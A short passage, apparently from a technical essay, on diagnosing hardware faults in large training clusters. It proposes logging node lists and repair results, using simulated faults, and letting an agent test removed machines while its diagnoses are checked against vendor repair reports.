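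The most useful additions would be the list of nodes for every job and the result of every repair. With both, readers could trace the ECC crash to a specific node and possibly a specific component. Software could save the node lists automatically. Vendors would have to cooperate to provide the repair results, and they may not want to publish how often their parts fail.

Even a detailed logbook lacks the results of tests that nobody ran. Simulated clusters and deliberately caused faults could help, though Ma and colleagues warn that simulated corruption may differ from the kind that occurs in production. Another option is to use machines that a system like ByteRobust has already removed from a run, which are faulty or at least suspected to be. An agent could spend days testing them while the main job continued, and evaluators could later check its diagnosis against the vendor's repair report.
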